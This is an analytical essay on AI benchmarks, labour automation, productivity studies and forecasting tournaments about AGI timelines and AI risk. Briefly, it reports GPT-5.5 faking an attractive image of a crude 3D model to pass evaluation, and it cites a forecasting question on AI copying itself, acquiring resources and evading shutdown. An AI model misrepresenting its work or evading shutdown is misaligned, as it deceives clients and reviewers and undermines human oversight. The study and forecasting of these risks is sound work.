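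The best system had an automation rate of 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out. Less than a year later, in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects, and 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the rise may come from a better setup. The first runs had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software. For each project, Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, a second AI agent to criticise its drafts, and a budget of $150, three times that of the other new models. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent after the designers added software and extended the time limit, so those two changes cannot explain most of the gain.

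The centre also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to accept earlier models' work at about the same overall rate as people did, then tested it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's AI systems are weak at operating 3D software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automatic scoring was a fair guide to which system was better, but it greatly exaggerated how much of the work each system could do.

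METR's time-horizon method does not work on the Remote Labor Index. The method assumes that tasks are harder for AI if they take people longer, but on this benchmark the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models cannot yet transcribe music well, which a professional does quickly, but they take only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. With at most 38 successes per model, the exact pattern is uncertain. Still, the results do not support extending METR's software trend to predict when freelance work will be automated.

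GDPval has 1,320 tasks, which took professionals about seven hours on average, and experts judge whether the AI's result or a professional's is better. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied another 14 percent, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 percent. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which suit language models, whereas the Remote Labor Index has more video, design and 3D modelling. Some GDPval tasks have also become easier, because about 5 percent are set at a time that has since passed. For example, a model asked to predict the energy market in early 2025 can now look up what happened.

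### What has happened in companies

If AI can do people's jobs, companies should start hiring fewer people. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) looked for this in 34.8 million US job advertisements. It measured each public company's exposure to AI agents by how closely the company's share price moved with the agents' total weekly use. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.1 percent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower over nine. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. This is some evidence that agents already affect hiring, but it does not show that AI is doing the work new hires would have done. Employers may be cutting back in anticipation, or the exposed companies may have something else in common that slowed their hiring.

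AI companies are a better place to look for effects on research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Anthropic made both measurements itself and used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 percent.

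The two findings are compatible. If Claude had done 26 percent of the work instantly and the staff had spent all their time on the other 74 percent, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. METR's November estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI implied either that Claude's share had grown a good deal or that Claude was also speeding up the work people led. METR put the company's overall pace at about twice its historical rate, whereas Anthropic had not found a doubling two months earlier.

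*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the codebase, normally after review by colleagues. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the earlier level.

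That figure includes the effects of everything that changed at the company, not only AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave about 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

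The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, so quality probably did not collapse, but the study did not measure what the extra code achieved. The gain was about 44 percent in newer codebases and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in those from before 2022. The difference may arise because AI struggles with code that has a long history, although the newer codebases also use more modern technology. The researchers consider the company a favourable case because it placed no limit on how much AI its developers could use.

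*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the tools' combined effect on each stage of the work.

| Measure | Level with AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
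| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The contrast between 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the commits include those by agents that work on their own, which cannot release software. Without these agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

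Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. At each stage, someone has to combine what AI produces with human effort such as reviewing, and neither can easily replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and here the estimate is 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made only for illustration), the output of one stage is:

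output = (½ × AI work^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

AI work, human effort and output all start at 1. If AI work doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. Even with unlimited AI work, it rises by only 26 percent. The gain shrinks again at the next stage unless AI also helps there.

Earlier AI tools did worse in a 2025 randomised trial by METR, which Demirer and colleagues cite. Experienced developers were 19 percent slower with the tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was a speedup, though it concerns much newer models and a whole company's research. The 19 percent figure is therefore mostly of historical interest, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

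### Two readings of the gap

People who agree that AI does much better on tests than at work can still disagree about why. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI mostly speeds up parts of the work that earlier technology had already made quick, while better models do not remove the real obstacles, such as regulation. If so, the tests do not measure what holds the work back. Their view implies that by late 2028 most of today's benchmarks will have saturated, while hiring, software releases and the use of new products will have changed only gradually.

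Others see the gap as a delay. Better models could take over reviewing and releasing code as well as writing it, and companies could reorganise around them. Demirer told Eastwood that companies could start by making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages of the work. If the delay is short, over the next two years releases should start to catch up with commits, the Remote Labor Index should keep climbing steeply, and the fall in job advertisements should reach senior jobs.

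The GitHub results offer a rough check on whether the gap was already closing. Autocomplete, the oldest tool, raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent. Agents that work alongside the developer then raised commits by about another 70 percent and releases by another 20 percent. Releases rose a little over a quarter as much as commits in both cases, so although the agents were much more powerful, no larger a share of their benefit reached the finished product. The rise on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence for the delay, because a project counts only if a client would accept the final product. Those projects are still self-contained, however, and a company that released more software would also need people to use it.

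### What the two sides agreed on

The best-known opponents in this argument have tried to establish where they agree. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement from November 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* co-authors: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

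They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | Agreement | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It spreads gradually, and people move to other tasks as AI takes over some of them | The *AI 2027* authors think this may stop being true shortly before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI within ten years | Its effects would not be normal | The *AI 2027* authors think it more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, and think that building it requires slow feedback from the real world |
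| Benchmarks | Most will probably saturate soon, possibly by 2027 or 2028, and high scores overstate real usefulness | By how much |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors expect a fix within about ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor much later |
| Early 2029 | Strong AGI has probably not arrived, and most people still have jobs | The *AI 2027* authors only just agree. Their medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
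| Size of the effect | At least as large as the internet's | Whether something far larger follows quickly |
| Safety and policy | Nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human values. AI should not control critical systems, companies should be open about their work and accept audits, and governments need more expertise. Wider use of AI is generally good, but rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether other safeguards would still work on strong AGI without a solution to that problem |

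Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* about benchmarks less than it may seem. They think benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a system could beat experts on SWE-bench and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that the gap between benchmarks and real work is important, but still treats some tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. These include RE-Bench, the starting point for its timelines model. Both sides expected AI to saturate benchmarks, so saturation does not show which side is right.

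A year later, the prediction about benchmarks looks good. The statement named ARC-AGI-3 as a test that might saturate by 2027 or 2028, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on it in September 2026 with OpenAI's preferred settings. Other points of agreement look weaker. All five authors expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's claimed proofs of open problems already cast doubt on that, if they hold up and mathematics counts as science. Some of the *AI 2027* authors also seem to no longer think strong AGI will probably arrive after 2028, since their group's November forecasts for similar AI before 2028 ran as high as 65 percent.

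### Why a middle position is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that choosing a date halfway between the two sides easily leads to an inconsistent position, because the two views rest on different accounts of what causes change. In the *AI 2027* account, AI automates AI research, and the far more capable systems that result help to remove the other obstacles. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the obstacles lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

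This is a good argument against averaging dates, but it does not rule out every intermediate view. Someone could consistently expect AI research to speed up enormously while hospitals and courts take decades to change. They would have to explain why much more capable AI could not remove the barriers there, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also hard to test with news about AI models. They say the disappointing release of GPT-5 should not have made it more convincing, and a breakthrough should not make it less convincing, because it concerns AI's effects, not its abilities. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2035, they decline to give a scenario because they think the future depends too much on human choices. But they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI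 systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

The two sides also disagree about how much people use AI today. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The percentages describe different uses, and neither shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a system, from diffusion, which requires them to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day.

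The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace. In its scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own systems, so the barriers that slow adoption in hospitals hardly apply to them.

The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea of a fixed speed limit on how fast AI can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could test them on real roads. The group answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would not need decades of data. But teenagers have spent years learning how people and objects move before they drive. Their example shows that fast learning is possible, but it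 doesn't show that AI is about to achieve it.

AI companies offer the most direct test of the two accounts because they face the fewest outside obstacles. If AI led more and more of their research while progress stayed near its old rate, that would be evidence against the *AI 2027* account. A lasting speed-up caused by AI would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's account, although they could still reply that the rest of the economy had not changed. Anthropic's September report was closer to the first outcome, while METR's November report was closer to the second, if AI was the main cause of the acceleration.

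## What forecasting tournaments found when opponents debated and were scored

A joint statement like the one by the *AI 2027* team and their critics records where two sides agree, but it does not show who forecasts better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a contest that could show this, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute gave them four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, and kept their forecasts to compare with events.

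### Four months of argument

The questions ranged from benchmark scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

An organiser can pay for accuracy when a question resolves in two years, but not when it resolves in 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament therefore tried bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

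The groups still disagreed widely at the end, most of all about AI. In the table, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The expert figures for AI come only from the AI experts.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
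| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones. Participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format. One doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects well in written comment threads. Another often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. According to a third commenter, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so many of the people best placed to argue for the experts' view had left.

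Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest that people look for confirmation more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

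The first finding is weak support, because anyone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous after 2030 would forecast the same way. Overestimating other people's worry is an error about people, not about AI. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters did not change their forecasts.

The size of the gap may also depend on how the question was asked. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The format probably affects experienced forecasters less, but nobody had tested this.

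### How the forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
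| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had thought all of these results unlikely. The experts' central forecast for the Olympiad result was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI achieved it in 2025.

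The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models led to all four, so the true ratio is probably much closer to that for a single result, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

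Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One reason the experts and superforecasters scored so similarly is that the experts did worse on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were more than 30 times too high.

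In both AI and climate, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have been optimistic about progress in their own subjects, and two fields are too few to tell which.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

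The success of these rules is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, such as the use of nuclear weapons, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions, but it must have failed badly on the four AI results in the table.

### Earlier and later forecasts of benchmarks

Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress on the MATH benchmark. In August 2021, when the best score was about 7 percent, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict future best scores. Their central forecast was about 13 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. But as he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 percent in June 2022, nearly the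 score they had forecast for June 2025.

Participants in the 2022 tournament could revise their forecasts until the end of October, four months after Minerva's result. They still expected too little progress on this benchmark, even though they knew, or could have known, that skilled forecasters had just been badly wrong about it.

More recent one-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the best scores of that year. On FrontierMath, forecasters predicted 40 percent and the best score was 40.7. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they predicted 60 percent and the best score was 72.6. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, which they underestimated by 20 points.

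Some of these forecasts were easier than those made in 2021, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The best FrontierMath score had already jumped from 2 to 24 percent with OpenAI's o3 model, so forecasters had a recent example of fast progress. The survey still counts against the idea that people always underestimate AI, although the forecasts that missed by a wide margin were too low.

### Whether a good record identifies the right long-range view

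The tournament allowed an early check of whether forecasters' track records help in choosing between rival AGI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the quarters' estimates of risk by 2100. Accuracy had almost no relationship to these estimates, and its correlations with views on various long-range risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

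The most accurate forecasters did not mostly hold one view of the distant future, which is the tournament's most important result for AGI timelines. If they had, outsiders would have had a reason to adopt that view without judging the arguments themselves. Instead, two people who did equally well at predicting the last three years may hold opposite views about 2100.

The result leaves open whether skill at short-range forecasting helps over long periods. Nobody yet knows who is right about 2100, so the institute could compare people's short-range accuracy only with their opinions about 2100, not with their long-range accuracy. Luck also strongly affects anyone's score on 38 questions over less than three years, and it can hide a real correlation. The score also combined AI with subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. On the four AI results alone, the group that was more worried about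 AI did better, though this compares only two groups.

Findings about views on catastrophe also might not apply to AGI dates. Forecasts of next year's MATH score and of AGI's arrival both depend on how fast AI improves. The chance of extinction also depends on how AI behaves and how governments respond, and a MATH score provides little evidence about either.

There is little other evidence. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were open for 214 days on average. In a 2023 study of 25-year forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues found that experts beat simple historical averages on at least some kinds of question, though their forecasts were much less accurate than two-year ones.

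The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. A single question can provide strong evidence against people who gave an event a very low probability, but only very weak evidence for them. If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, the result will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91.

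### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Critics of the tournament suggested that participants had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the smaller, more intensive project that the institute ran in response. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of the worried group.

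The project was about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Its results apply only indirectly to AGI timelines, because it was not about when AGI will arrive.

The two sides debated online and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Between the start and the end, the worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

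Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so whether they moved toward the worried group depends on which average is used.

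The two groups gave similar odds that something close to AGI will arrive by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by then, and the median was 88 percent in the worried group and 90 percent among the sceptics. The groups disagreed about when AI will have displaced humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

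The 405-year gap means that people can agree that very capable AI is coming and still disagree sharply about what it will do. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many uncommon tasks would still require people. Part of the gap may come from the question's wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether humans would count as displaced if they chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served their interests, and the wording leaves this unclear.

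The agreement on 2100 is also compatible with wide disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects such AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2075 could both give it a 90 percent chance by the end of the century.

### How much a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organisers collected forecasts on the best of them, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. To compare these cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a measure that accounts for both how much each answer would change someone's view and how likely that answer is. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen is a poor crux, because people should expect to learn little from the answer.

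In one of their examples, a worried participant starts at 25 percent. A crux has a 20 percent chance of being answered yes. If it is, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and otherwise it rises to 29.7. The two outcomes, weighted by their chances, average 25 percent, as they must:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The estimate will move by about 7.5 points on average. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead of points, because they regard a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent as more significant than one from 15 to 18. The following formula reproduces their figures, with logarithms to base 10:

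uncertainty = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Here *p* is the person's estimate. Uncertainty is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100. At 25 percent it is 0.244. The answer to the crux has a 20 percent chance of moving the estimate to 6.2 percent, where uncertainty would be 0.101, and an 80 percent chance of moving it to 29.7 percent, where uncertainty would be 0.264. The expected uncertainty after the answer is therefore 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or 0.231. The value of the crux is the difference, 0.013, which is about 5 percent of the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe (0.244).

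At least half of the worried participants had a question worth that much to them, and at least half of the sceptics had one worth 9.5 percent. These values are low, but not extremely low. By the same formula, the test that would move a forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 from 30 percent to either 39 or 10 percent is worth about 8 percent to her.

A crux can matter to both sides and still not bring them together. The best cruxes are those where both sides agree on what each answer would imply but disagree about which answer is likely. In another example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives extinction from AI a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 40 percent. Both would go to 90 percent if AI caused an enormous rise in economic growth, and below 1 percent if it did not. Alice thinks there is a 1 percent chance of such a rise and Bob thinks there is a 44 percent chance, so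 they will nearly agree about extinction once they know whether it has happened.

The project found nothing like this. The table shows five of the questions, with the worried group's median first and the sceptics' second. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Alignment researchers try to make AI reliably follow human intentions.

| Question for 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
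|---|---|---|---|
| Have at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32% / 0.10% |
| Does the median superforecaster give extinction from AI at least a 5% chance? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| Has METR or a similar group found that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.10% |
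| Has AI solved novel mathematics problems? | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.10% |
| Has the US economy grown by at least 4% a year on average since 2023? | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not fit together exactly. Each side's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the median sceptic would not change their view at all. The question about economic growth, a common subject in public debate, had no value to the median person on either side, and AI that solved new mathematics problems would have changed little.

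The question about METR was one of the best shared cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5 percent. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1 percent. A no would reassure the worried side a little, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

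Arithmetic partly explains this. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1 percent cannot consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already averages out to 0.1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

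### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the groups disagreed because they had not understood each other, and found moderate evidence against this. At the end, both sides listed the best arguments for low and high risk, and the lists were very similar. For example, both knew that the sceptics thought it extremely hard to kill everyone and distrusted long chains of theory. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and it is possible to summarise an argument well without appreciating how strong it is. But the participants had spent 80 hours on the subject, so lack of time is no longer a convincing explanation.

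The groups remained far apart on the risk even when told to assume that a particular event had happened by 2030, so their disagreement did not come mainly from different expectations about that period. They did give very different chances to some events, such as METR finding dangerous abilities. The finding has important limits, because the organisers did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, and there may be better questions that nobody thought of. Participants may also have imagined different events from the same words. If asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture an incident that only technically counts.

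There was stronger evidence that the groups differed about the longer term. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the median forecast was 40 percent in the worried group and 30 percent among the sceptics. These totals were similar, but the worried group placed most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over centuries. Much of their dispute about catastrophe was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, rather than when AGI would arrive.

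The last explanation was that the two sides see the world differently. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This explanation fits what participants wrote, but it is harder to test than the others because no event in 2030 will show whether the world usually changes slowly. The disagreement between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on the slow spread of earlier technologies, is similar.

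The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the project cannot show how often ordinary disagreements about AI persist after discussion. AGI dates should also be easier to debate productively than catastrophe by 2100, because events before 2030 are bound to provide more evidence about AGI by 2035 than about the end of the century.

### The expert panel since 2025

The tournament collected forecasts only in 2022. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose median AGI date of 2050 is the one most often contrasted with AI companies' dates. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that also surveys members of the public. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. Sarma and colleagues point out that this can help separate real changes of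 mind from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

In the panel's first full report, Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The panel seems to have repeated the tournament's mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth round of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The median forecasts were low for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, although members disagreed widely.

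One of the panel's best-known questions is hard to interpret. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. An answer of 25 percent for rapid progress could mean that the panelist saw a one-in-four chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, or that the panelist was sure of a borderline outcome that a quarter of the panel would call rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its wording of the result.

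A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), argues that even the "slow progress" description amounts to AGI or something close to it. That is exaggerated, at least for physical work, because the description has factory robots doing repetitive tasks that need little adaptability. But the post is right that the question had no suitable option for anyone who expected AI to stall. They would have had to choose "slow progress", which would make them look more optimistic about AI than they were. The spring 2026 AGI question avoided this problem by asking for dates.

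It is still unclear whether members moved their AGI dates after underestimating AI. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first round for the first time, but it was about AI's effect on society by 2040, not AGI. The next two rounds covered other subjects. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarian government, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on health, wealth and well-being.

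The panel could answer the question by asking members for AGI dates again and comparing these with their earlier ones. A member who had underestimated benchmark scores could accept the error and still keep the same date if they think benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires. The institute could find out how common that view is by asking members, before the next results arrive, how much a given score would change their AGI forecast.

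## What happened when people bet on AI milestones

Two people who bet on a forecast have to write down what would prove one of them wrong. The loser pays, and anyone can look up the terms afterwards. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks public commentators should work this way. In his "Bettor's Oath", quoted by Metaculus, a person promises to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant" when a claim is challenged.

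*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows that agreeing on terms takes work. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 that, by the end of 2033, US economic output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho took the other side. Both sides measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession cannot win the bet. If official statistics count AI systems in the population, the bettors will still count only humans. But the terms do not require AI to cause the growth.

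The odds are also some evidence of what each side believes. MacAskill's side risks $1 to win $4, so it profits on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

### The 2022 offer against short timelines

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30 percent. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven events and offered to bet at even odds that at most one would happen before 2026, or to risk $1 to win $3 that at most one would happen before 2030.

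The table gives the events and what Barnett thought of them when he looked back on the bet.

| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run costing $1 billion or using more than 10^30 calculations | Likely if computing power kept doubling every six months |
| Over 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
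| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Wrong programs could pass its tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been told |
| A robot that does the dishes with a dishwasher, reliably and nearly as fast as a person | Still hard |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

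Two people took the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one.

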